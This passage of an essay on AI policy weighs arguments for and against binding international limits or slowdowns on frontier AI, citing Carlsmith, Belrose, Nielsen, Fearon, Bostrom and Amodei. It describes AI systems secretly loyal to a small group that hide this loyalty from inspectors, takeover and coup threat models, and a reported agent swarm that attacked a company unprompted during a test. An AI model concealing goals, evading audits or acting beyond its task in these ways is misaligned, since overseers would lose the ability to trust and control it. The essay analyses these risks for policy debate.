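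Chips are only part of the problem, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. At the 8-month rate, if the leading developers stopped, a hidden project with a tenth of their compute would need about 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years, to match them. A project with a hundredth of their compute would need about four and a half years. Progress would probably slow during a pause, since fewer researchers would have large machines to experiment on, although AI systems that do research could speed it up again.

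An agreement that has to last longer than this must also restrict research into algorithms, which small groups can do without conspicuous buildings. Carlsmith thinks that the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody was doing such research would quickly become "extremely scary", even with technology to protect privacy. So while states might be able to enforce an agreement for a few years by counting chips and inspecting data centres, enforcing one for decades would require them to monitor people.

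### The risk of a permanent global authority

Belrose fears that an organisation able to enforce a pause worldwide would never go away. She thinks the global governance required would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny, which she considers an existential catastrophe in itself. She cites Matthew Barnett's examination of the possibility that a pause might continue indefinitely. As training hardware becomes cheaper and smaller, an authority has to reach further into ordinary life each year to keep a ban effective. Pope added that AI already favours large, centralised organisations and that policy should not strengthen this tendency.

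Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI will not be the last digital technology with both civilian and dangerous uses, so powers that governments acquire to limit it could become a lasting authority over what people may build, publish and research. The nuclear regime, by contrast, did not need rebuilding every few years.

Opponents of binding limits recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software, proposed that it should always be able to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The episode shows how badly governments can misjudge a technology when they restrict it as a precaution. It also shows that such powers can be rolled back, but this happened because independent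 courts could overrule the government, and a global authority might have no court above it.

Carlsmith's own worry about concentrated power depends on whether the body that approves AI systems must also build them. Within a country, the two roles can be separate. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making any, and several manufacturers compete under its rules. An AI regulator could work the same way. A company would submit its safety case, and officials with no stake in the race would examine it, keep the company's secrets, and decide whether the company could go ahead.

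The arrangement breaks down between rival states. Suppose an American company wants to train its next model and sends its safety case to an international body. The body cannot judge the case without learning a lot about the company's methods. Some of the body's staff come from China or might secretly work for China, so Washington would expect the methods to leak. The leaked methods might then help a hidden Chinese project, which would shorten the time the agreement could safely last. The country in the lead has the most to lose from such leaks, and its consent matters most.

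States could avoid the problem by sharing their methods freely, but the leading state would lose its advantage. They could halt development with no procedure for approving further work, but that would rule out safe work too. Or one coalition could impose limits on its adversaries and decide for itself what is safe. It would then be regulator, developer and military enforcer at once, and this option worries Carlsmith most, even if the coalition is democratic. A single international project raises a similar problem, since the approvers would control the systems they approve.

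Not every limit has this effect. A company that slows down on its own gives no one else power over AI. Leaving AI unregulated also concentrates power in whichever company or country wins the race. Opponents of binding rules sometimes compare a treaty with a world in which power stays widely spread, but that world may not be the alternative to a treaty.

### Delay and lost ground

If advanced AI could cure diseases and extend lives, people will die during a slowdown who would otherwise have lived. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that considers only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom concluded that, even if the danger starts out very high, it is usually worth delaying for a few years at most. The danger has to fall fast enough each year to outweigh the deaths in the meantime.

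Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75 percent a year, while Bostrom uses 2.5 percent. For civilisation, Carlsmith assumes a 0.1 percent yearly risk of other existential catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic. He assumes that safe superintelligence would remove all these risks, which is generous to opponents of delay. Another year's delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by more than the relevant yearly risk.

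These figures give a rough idea of how much delay someone who thinks AI is easy to control should accept. If a slowdown could completely eliminate the 1 percent risk that Pope and Belrose estimated, that would justify a delay of about five months on Bostrom's figure for present people, 16 months on Carlsmith's, and ten years on the figure for civilisation. So even such a person should not reject every delay as too long, if they care enough about future generations. They would still have to weigh the other drawbacks of an agreement, and a real slowdown would not eliminate the whole risk.

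Belrose also expects AI capabilities to jump when a pause ends, leaving developers little time to find and fix problems. If the agreement limits model training but not chips, the computing power a given sum buys would keep doubling about every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021. It would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty.

Democracies might also lose ground to authoritarian states, and Carlsmith describes several ways this could happen. Democracies might regulate their own companies while other countries do not, an international limit might give a trailing state time to catch up, or a shared process for approving models might give that state the leader's methods. In the worst case, an authoritarian government would gain permanent military and economic dominance. Carlsmith criticises people in AI safety for not wanting to admit this trade-off. Some of them assume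 that permanent authoritarian rule could not be remotely as bad as extinction, and others that nobody will be able to control superintelligence anyway. He finds neither a sufficient reason to ignore the trade-off.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about international races. They argue that if a country adopts AI carelessly, most of the accidents happen at home, as with nuclear power, which never set off an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. But they explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis. Governments fear falling behind mainly because a rival might use AI militarily, so the comparison with nuclear power does little to reassure them.

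### If only today's systems are controllable

Present systems may be easy to correct because their mistakes are visible and survivable. Byrnes argued that nearly all of Pope and Belrose's case would no longer hold if developers trained future AI differently. In the comments on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Belrose denied that her arguments require advanced AI to resemble a language model. She thinks they hold for almost any system, provided that developers still align it with white-box optimisation rather than with prompts or with rewards and punishments. Another commenter doubted that the risk could be below 1 percent without a concrete plan for using each generation of AI to align the next, and asked for more than a feeling that iterative design should work.

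Belrose's optimism depends on gradual progress. She believes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from a "fast takeoff", in which AI capabilities jump so quickly that trusted older systems cannot help to check the new ones. She objects to a pause partly because she expects it to cause such a jump. But a jump might also happen without a pause, for instance if AI systems began to do most AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think automation is more likely to increase gradually than suddenly. Someone who disagreed with them could accept everything Belrose says about white boxes and still want limits.

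If more capable AI systems could not be controlled, some drawbacks of an agreement would shrink. Enforcement would be just as intrusive and a global authority just as dangerous, but delay would do less harm, because the benefits it postpones would arrive only if the systems were safe. Falling behind a rival would also matter less, because a rival that could not control its AI would gain no lasting advantage from having it first.

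Belrose says her opposition to a pause does not rest on any one argument. She thinks a global pause that achieves its goals is unlikely ever to happen, and that if one did, it would do more harm than good because of the risk of tyranny. Neither claim depends on alignment being easy, so she could concede that it is hard and still oppose a pause.

Her conclusion would be much less secure, though. Suppose that permanent tyranny and an AI takeover are equally bad. If the risk of takeover is 1 percent, nobody should accept an agreement that adds more than 1 percentage point of tyranny risk, but a government that thinks alignment is moderately hard could accept far more. Her claim about feasibility also depends on beliefs about alignment. She expects governments to refuse partly because she thinks they are unlikely to become as worried about alignment as the pessimists are. If clear evidence of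 danger appeared, more governments might agree.

Carlsmith asks people who find loss of control far-fetched what would change their minds and what they would then support. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a partial answer, advising policymakers to become better prepared to change course if AI does not develop as expected. In the meantime, they cautiously recommend promoting competition and the open release of models, though they concede that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so a government that follows this advice gives up some of its ability to change course.

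### Sunset clauses and divided oversight

To guard against abuse by the institutions that enforce an agreement, Carlsmith suggests transparency requirements, oversight split among several independent bodies, and sunset clauses, which end the institutions' powers on a set date unless states renew them.

A sunset clause addresses Belrose's fear of permanence, because the authority can continue only if its members agree to renew it. But it also sets a date on which restrictions may end all at once. After a ten-year agreement that had not restricted chips, developers could immediately use the 16-fold gain in hardware. States could phase the limits out gradually, but Belrose doubts that governments would manage a careful schedule. If the danger has not passed by the expiry date, states will probably renew the agreement, and repeated renewals would make the authority permanent in practice.

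Dividing oversight makes it harder for a single official or government to misuse the system. But it doesn't stop leaks and may make them more likely, since each additional body that examines a safety case adds people who learn a developer's methods. Carlsmith hopes that AI-assisted verification or more neutral evaluators might help, but he still counts the sharing of secrets among the biggest obstacles to cooperation.

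A narrow agreement avoids many of the drawbacks. States could limit large-scale computing for a few years and tighten the limit as algorithms improve, without monitoring individual researchers. Carlsmith thinks that under such rules a large coalition could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building world-ending AI. If the agreement only froze AI development, rivals would not need to inspect each other's methods, but they would also have no way to approve further development. This would suit a government that expects a few years of safety research to be enough. A government that expects to need decades would still face the surveillance of research that Belrose, Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

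## Reasons for binding rules that hold even if alignment is easy

If alignment turns out to be easy and every AI system does exactly what its operator wants, a government would have no reason to fear its own AI. But some other operators would be hostile governments, criminals or terrorists. The case against binding limits may hold for treaties aimed at loss of control, but it doesn't settle whether states could deal with the remaining dangers through their own laws.

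In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the researcher Michael Nielsen says he thinks the main danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it confers, whether people or machines end up wielding it, rather than loss of control. He builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that there may be a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity or kill most people. Nobody knows of such a "recipe for ruin", as Nielsen calls it, but he expects superintelligence to speed up science so much that it might quickly find one that people would have taken centuries to discover. He therefore treats alignment as a subsidiary goal, which may be necessary for safety but would eventually make the world less safe if pursued alone.

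### Misuse by states and small groups

Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to help design, make and release a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and passes between people who have no symptoms. If alignment is easy, a developer can train its model to refuse reliably. But anyone who has the model's weights can then just as easily train it to obey them instead. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to produce pandemic agents.

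Some people would ask for such a virus. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training, and its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. According to a historian whom Nielsen quotes, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. James Fearon, a political scientist who doubts most claims that AI will transform war, considers this kind of threat the bigger one. He writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a Perry World House essay collection, that if AI let individuals everywhere build and release deadly pathogens, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. He worries somewhat less about governments, because they have to fear retaliation and infecting their own populations.

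The main objection is that knowing how to make a weapon is only part of the work. Aum's attacks killed dozens of people, a tiny fraction of the number its stockpile could have killed. Fearon notes that producing and delivering an agent on an industrial scale brings new difficulties and makes detection more likely. A pathogen that spreads by itself would avoid some of these difficulties, but he cites a 2025 review that found experts divided on whether anyone could design an effective one.

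The case is weaker for cyberattacks. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same collection, expects capable AI to replace much of the expertise and research infrastructure that a crippling attack now requires. But defenders can use the same systems to find and repair weaknesses, and a software patch can reach people faster than a vaccine. Fearon leaves open which side would gain.

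The risk of misuse is a reason to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, perhaps temporarily. Brundage expects a period in which only the most capable systems give attackers much help, and he wants common standards to lengthen that period so that societies have more time to improve their defences. One possible standard is that getting dangerous help from a model should cost more than acquiring the same capability some other way. Suppose terrorists would otherwise have to pay scientists $2 million (an invented figure). A safeguard that someone could remove for $300 would then fall far short of the standard. Developers could still release models that lack dangerous knowledge.

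National law would not be enough, because pathogens and model weights can both cross borders. If one country allows a release, every other country's restrictions lose most of their effect. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, but Brundage thinks the norm against biological weapons has at least slowed their spread to smaller states and non-state groups. Fearon thinks the United States and China may come to share an interest in containing AI-powered biology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. He is much less hopeful about enforcement, because the same biological research has enormous benefits and inspectors would struggle to pick out the prohibited work. Brundage thinks it would be easier to stop the spread of frontier models than of biological knowledge, though limits might delay the models' spread only briefly if imitators keep catching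 up.

The rule also does not have to be about AI. States could agree to control the equipment that makes biological material and to screen orders for viral sequences, which would obstruct Nielsen's cultist no matter which AI model he used. Nielsen thinks dealing with problems as they arise, with AI's help, will work well in the short term, but he doubts it will last because institutions may not be able to keep up if capabilities jump.

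### War over the lead

A state may attack a stronger rival because it expects to be even weaker if it waits. Historians of international relations call this preventive war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) ask whether AI could cause such a war. Some analysts think the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others. If so, its rivals would have a reason to act before it finished.

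AI also makes it hard to see who is ahead. Governments can count planes and missiles, but tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, and a state may not know that an enemy has broken into its networks. Two governments could therefore go to war, each expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues also worry that a race would push states to automate military decisions, including nuclear ones, and leave less time to think in a crisis. In the extreme case, which Brundage calls a "flash war" after the 2010 stock market "flash crash", automated systems escalate a conflict before anyone can intervene.

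Rendall and colleagues do not think preventive war is inevitable, because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to destroy the rival's programme, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. They also do not see clear signs that China is racing to superintelligence. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans get there first and then copy them. But Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and that many advanced chips come from Taiwan, where a conflict is already possible.

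Easy alignment can increase the danger of war. If nobody can control superintelligence, the state that builds it gains nothing, and good evidence of that might persuade the leading state to stop. If alignment is easy, the winner gets a weapon it can control, so every successful test gives the leading state more reason to continue and its rival more reason to be afraid. Hard alignment doesn't remove the danger, since a government might attack to stop someone else from building an uncontrollable system, but it does give both sides a shared reason to settle.

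Fearon rejects the claim that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. His argument rests on the "secure second strike", which Nikita Lalwani described in an interview with 80,000 Hours as a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 percent of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. To avoid retaliation, a state with advanced AI would need either to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or to build an almost perfect defence.

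An attacker attempting a disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and buried stockpiles at once, in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no full rehearsal. Fearon does not see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success. The enemy could also add decoys or hide its submarines in large lakes. If the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the enemy would turn to other methods, such as smuggling small bombs into the attacker's cities. Fearon concludes that states have much less reason for arms racing or preventive attack than people assume. If he is right, the case for racing is much weaker, and so is the case for a treaty to prevent war.

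Rendall and colleagues reply that governments might act on a fear even if it is unfounded, and that a threat can be unfamiliar without being improbable. They suggest that people speculating about how superintelligence might defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how people would defeat them. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe how frightened states might protect their arsenals. They could give more people the authority to launch, build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically, or threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile and cause a nuclear winter. Each step would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence could themselves be dangerous.

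Whether a government should attack a rival that leads in AI depends on how likely the lead is to prove decisive and how likely the attack is to work. Suppose, using invented figures, that domination by the rival counts as a loss of 60, nuclear war counts as a loss of 100, and a strike on the rival's data centres carries a 30 percent chance of nuclear war. The strike then has an expected loss of 30. A government that sees a 10 percent chance that its rival's lead will prove decisive expects to lose 6 by waiting, so it should wait. At 70 percent it expects to lose 42, so it should attack if the strike is sure to work. If the strike has only an even chance of stopping the rival, it prevents an expected loss of 21 but adds one of 30, so the government should wait. Peace in this example therefore depends on what leaders believe about the value of a lead and the effectiveness of an attack.

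Fearon's reassurance also applies mainly to states with nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib expect that the winner of the AI race would start more proxy wars, because nobody would credibly threaten nuclear retaliation over them. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally have the most reason to want limits on the countries leading the race but are least able to obtain them.

The war argument supports two kinds of rule. One bans certain uses of AI, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep that decision. The other caps capability so that neither side leaps ahead. For this purpose, the cap could be high, or rise in agreed steps, as long as it applied equally to both. National law cannot give a rival that assurance, though a state can protect its own arsenal without anyone's consent.

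Rendall and colleagues are cautious about caps because they doubt that states would accept the monitoring and expect better algorithms to make any cap ineffective in the long run. They have more hope for shared safety research, and note that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing research makes sense while alignment is unsolved. If alignment is easy, governments have little safety research left to share, and sharing it does not reassure a state that fears a rival's fully obedient AI.

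### Seizure of power by whoever commands the AI

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people who could refuse, including officers who give illegal orders, soldiers who follow them and officials who keep working for the new rulers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines how AI could remove the need for their cooperation. As Fearon summarises it, a head of state, a military official or the leader of a frontier AI project could create a workforce of AI systems loyal to one person and perhaps in control of armies of robots and drones.

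AI systems could be secretly loyal to a small group. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a comparison with a human spy, in which the systems would appear to serve the law and the public while covertly advancing the group's interests. A few compromised systems could be copied to supply a whole workforce. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use AI systems internally, describes a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model and, with nobody overseeing them, start to use it to gather power.

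An unreliable AI would be of little use to plotters, since it might expose the plot, make disastrous mistakes or pursue its own goals. Easy alignment would solve these problems for them. Inspectors would still face a difficulty usually associated with hard alignment, because ordinary tests would probably miss a loyalty that a model had been trained to hide. Such a model would resemble Planner, the imaginary factory scheduler with a secret goal, except that someone would have given it the goal on purpose.

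A race makes a seizure of power more likely and its consequences worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, warn that a country or company at the frontier could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance, for instance by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping national and international rules in its own favour. A dictator could secure his position with drones and robots that follow every order. Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win the race partly because he fears that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues answer that an American monopoly could also empower dictators inside the United States, and that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder. Enforcing a treaty could also concentrate power.

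Aspiring dictators would also face practical limits. Fearon points out that turning even a brilliant idea into a weapon takes factories, organisations and thousands of small decisions by people with conflicting interests. A plotter with an obedient model but no robots would still need human help. The danger therefore depends heavily on how far a country has automated its army, police and civil service.

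National law can provide most of the protection against someone using AI to seize power. Legislators can require outside audits of powerful models, prevent any single executive from having unrestricted access, and forbid armed machines controlled by one person. These measures fail against a head of state who can ignore the courts, but such a government would be unlikely to honour a treaty on the subject either. The most plausible international rule is a ban on AI systems with concealed loyalties, with a right to test for them. States would have a selfish reason to accept it, because a country that buys its AI abroad needs to know that the system does not secretly serve the seller. The argument supports a cap on AI capability only where winning the AI race is what would allow someone to seize power.

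### Gradual loss of influence

People could also lose power without anyone taking it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because they depend on people. In the United States, workers have received around 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. The paper gives the example of states that live on oil revenue, which rely less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might also become less responsive to its citizens.

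Each step towards such a state could look sensible. A company that lets AI make its investment decisions beats one that waits for human approval, and a government that automates its defence gains an advantage over one that does not. This can happen even if every AI system follows its instructions. Suppose a country's output triples from 100 to 300 while the workers' share falls from 60 to 20 percent. Total wages stay at 60, so workers are no poorer on average. Kulveit and colleagues call this fall in share relative disempowerment. In the worse case, AI operations outbid people for land and energy until some cannot afford basic necessities.

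Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits and sharing them out, would move the problem elsewhere, because a population living on state payments would lose economic leverage over the government, which would gain leverage over the population. They also expect increasingly wealthy companies to influence politics and culture in favour of more automation.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. This is a serious weakness, because people who see their jobs and bargaining power disappearing have a motive to interrupt that progress while their votes still count. Kulveit and colleagues expect such resistance to weaken as AI gives states more influence over what people believe and do. It is an open question whether resistance would interrupt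 AI progress before it weakened too much. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking this with measures such as AI's share of national output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

This argument is hard to turn into a rule. There is no single act to ban, since each replacement of a person by AI is lawful and usually useful, and limits on the spread of AI would not address the problem. A cap on capability would slow the process but give up many of the benefits that make people want AI. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. National law could still reserve certain roles for people, such as judges, and a country would probably lose little by doing so alone. In the army and in export industries, a country that kept people in charge could fall behind its rivals, so the restriction might last only if other states adopted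 it too.

### Whether alignment research brings the dangers closer

Nielsen goes further and argues that much alignment research makes matters worse. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Paul Christiano and others developed partly with safety in mind. It made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience, and ChatGPT's success helped start the current AI race. Companies pay for this kind of safety because it helps them sell AI. They have much less reason to pay for protection against the spread of dangerous technologies, so the most important safety work gets too little money.

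He also thinks a world of aligned superintelligences would be unstable. Unless one organisation gained totalitarian dominance, others would build their own superintelligences, and some would serve conflicting purposes. Dominance by one organisation would be a seizure of power, and superintelligences with conflicting purposes would recreate the conditions for war and misuse, so he believes solving alignment would be nowhere near enough.

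One product is weak evidence that alignment research speeds up AI overall, since companies might soon have found another way to make chatbots acceptable. Nielsen himself also gives a reason to doubt the fear about destructive power. He imagines telling people in 5000 BCE that individuals would one day have 1,000 times as much destructive power. They would have expected ruin, but societies developed the rule of law and the separation of powers. He replies that nobody should assume governance will improve quickly enough this time. He does not propose a treaty, and when he asks what to do instead of alignment work, he writes, "I wish I knew." He does advise strengthening institutions and defences outside the AI companies.

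### How strict the rules would have to be

People who think alignment is very hard want a halt that binds even the most careful developer. The reasons for binding rules that would hold even if alignment were easy mostly call for weaker restrictions. To prevent misuse, states could restrict the release of dangerous models while supervised laboratories continued to build them. To prevent war, rivals could advance at the same pace. Audits and divided authority would protect against most seizures of power, and states could reserve particular jobs for people without stopping research. These restrictions could also end without a scientific breakthrough in alignment, for instance once countries had better vaccines and more secure nuclear forces.

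These lighter rules conflict, however. If states keep the strongest models away from terrorists, only a few governments and companies will have them, which makes a seizure of power easier. If states let everyone have the models, terrorists will have them too. A halt avoids this choice because the models would not be built. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty would impose a halt, says it would reduce other risks besides misalignment. For someone who expects AI to stay under control, that benefit requires a large sacrifice, because a halt also gives up cures and growth that could have been safe.

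If alignment is easy, a long halt is justified only if AI poses some other severe danger. There might be a recipe for ruin so cheap that defences could never catch up, or a lead in AI might cancel nuclear deterrence. Someone who thinks either is likely could reasonably want rules as strict as those alignment pessimists want. Someone who shares Fearon's doubts about a decisive advantage and expects defences to keep up would still have good reason to support binding limits on the spread of the most dangerous capabilities and human control of nuclear launch decisions, but little reason to support an open-ended halt.

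## If alignment is moderately hard: slowing down together

If alignment is moderately hard, researchers can solve it, but perhaps not before companies build the systems that need it. Each generation of AI brings new safety problems, and researchers have only until the next generation arrives to deal with them. Competition between companies and countries determines how much time they get, and nothing ensures that it is enough.

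Carlsmith bases his case for restraint on realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only by slowing down. He argues that if opponents admit such scenarios exist but reject every way of slowing down, their plan for those scenarios is to die. Someone who thinks loss of control is a fantasy can still consistently oppose any slowdown. Carlsmith wants states to be able to slow down if the evidence calls for it, which he calls "building the brakes", but he does not conclude that they should stop now whatever the consequences. He thinks even limited or temporary success could make a significant difference.

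A cautious company can slow down by itself, but only for as long as its lead lasts. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, explains why pausing may set a company back further in the future. If OpenAI stopped for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead. But a competitor that had automated all of its research and could run thousands of AI researchers around the clock might do several months' worth of work in that time. She notes that OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A limit that binds every developer at once would remove the disadvantage of pausing.

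### What the advocates ask for

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. The letter asks the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter does not ask for a slowdown to begin or specify how long one should last.

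The signatories also disagree with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments that some of them added. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes the tools will not become excessive. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but much weaker evidence that they would use it.

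Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower AI development because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. Under his plan, each company first gives outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

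Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it to advance alignment. Companies would keep training models but take the time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it. He does not want China to overtake the United States in the meantime, and he backs restrictions on selling it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Under his plan, allies would slow down together while export controls held back China, which may or may not join them.

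In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the whole frontier. He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, and postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January.

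A waiting period limits how often a new model can help build its successor. If nothing else took any time, a 14-day wait would allow 26 such rounds a year, and a 90-day wait would allow only four. But researchers can keep working with the older model while they wait, so four 90-day waits would not delay progress by a full year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. A waiting period would probably do more to prevent further acceleration than to cancel the current speedup.

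Christiano wants to act sooner. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton's public series. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that the chance was about even if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He stressed that any such number is a subjective opinion, because nobody has a model or a set of similar past events to base it on. The host, Rob Wiblin, summarises Christiano's advice as probably to slow down now, until people have the security, governance and risk management they need to slow down later, when it matters most.

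That ties the length of the slowdown to a condition instead of a date. The letter asks governments to build the brakes while development continues, but Christiano fears that at the present pace the brakes will not be ready in time. Carlsmith expects restrictions on computing power to hold for at least a few years but probably not for decades. He pictures them applying again at each new level of capability, rather than one pause after which the race resumes. Developers could get approval for the next step once they had met the standard for it.

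### When delay pays

Even if everyone complies, slowing down leaves people exposed to other dangers in the meantime. On Carlsmith's figures for these risks, 0.75 percent a year for an individual and 0.1 percent a year for civilisation, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

The rule comes from comparing two chances of success. Let R be the chance that superintelligence built today ends in catastrophe, R′ the chance if developers wait a year, and b the other risk that people run during that year. Building now succeeds with probability 1 − R. Waiting succeeds with probability (1 − b)(1 − R′), because people have to survive the year first. Waiting is therefore better when

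R − R′ > b(1 − R′).

If the risk from AI is low, the right-hand side is almost equal to b, which gives Carlsmith's rule. If the risk is high, an even smaller reduction in risk justifies waiting, because people who will probably die if superintelligence is built have little to lose by postponing it. For example, with R′ at 90 percent and b at 0.75 percent, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.075 percentage points.

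This shows only whether one more year of delay is worthwhile. The best total delay depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. The table below gives the number of years after which further delay is no longer worthwhile, assuming for illustration that the risk starts at 20 percent and halves either every two years or every ten.

| Other risk per year | AI risk halves every 2 years | AI risk halves every 10 years |
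|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's figure for a person alive today) | 3 years | No delay |
| 0.75% (Carlsmith's figure for a person alive today) | 6 years | 10 years |
| 0.1% (Carlsmith's figure for civilisation) | 12 years | 38 years |

When safety research is quick, every row supports a delay of at least three years, and the first two years cut the risk from 20 to 10 percent. When it is slow, the best delay ranges from none, for someone who cares only about living people and uses Bostrom's figure, to more than a generation, for someone who cares about civilisation. Carlsmith expects the early years to help most, because researchers can solve the easiest problems first.

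The rule also counts against some advocates of restraint. Carlsmith complains that they sometimes talk as if a slowdown were worthwhile even at a risk of 1 percent or less, no matter how slowly safety improves, or demand something like a formal proof of safety before the slowdown ends. If a 1 percent risk halved every two years, the first year of waiting would remove about 0.3 percentage points. That is enough to justify waiting by the figure for civilisation, but not by either figure for individuals.

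Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the people alive now and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In his simplest calculation, going ahead raises their life expectancy even if the chance of catastrophe is as high as 97 percent. If people have about 40 years left on average, that figure implies that safe superintelligence would give them more than a thousand years, because a 3 percent chance of it has to be worth more than 40 certain years.

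Bostrom's other models account for safety progress, quality of life, and people's preference for benefits that come sooner. He finds that high risks are still often worth accepting, and that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay further, presumably because the old and the sick are least able to wait. According to Carlsmith's summary, Bostrom's limit of a few years' delay holds even if the initial risk is 99 percent. Under many assumptions, Bostrom's best plan is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

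Carlsmith thinks it would be a glaring moral omission to leave out future people when deciding whether to risk the whole future. He also doubts that Bostrom's model captures what living people want, because it implies they should be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, and they are not. He thinks Bostrom's yearly death risk of 2.5 percent is too high. Other readers disliked the idea of accepting a gamble that would probably kill everyone for a small chance of very long lives. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who was 58 when he replied to Bostrom, is one of the people whose interests Bostrom's paper is meant to serve. In *Full speed ahead*, he called accelerationism abhorrent in the present circumstances and worried that AI would kill him before he turned 65.

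Bostrom claims less than these critics fear. In the preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he put off a planned second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk. He also warns that other factors matter for the best timing overall. For people who care only about their own generation, his paper is strong evidence against an open-ended delay. But it doesn't contradict Carlsmith about the first few years of delay, which can be justified even with Bostrom's yearly risk if safety research goes well.

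Both of them treat the yearly risk of other disasters as steady, but it could change during a slowdown. Carlsmith notes that AI tools short of superintelligence might lower this risk by improving medicine, which would make waiting less dangerous. But existing AI could also put biological weapons within reach of more people faster than defences improve. That would make waiting more dangerous, and it is a reason to slow down earlier, before such systems spread. Carlsmith also expects new dangers in the years after safe superintelligence arrives, so his assumption that it would remove every other risk makes delay look worse than it probably is.

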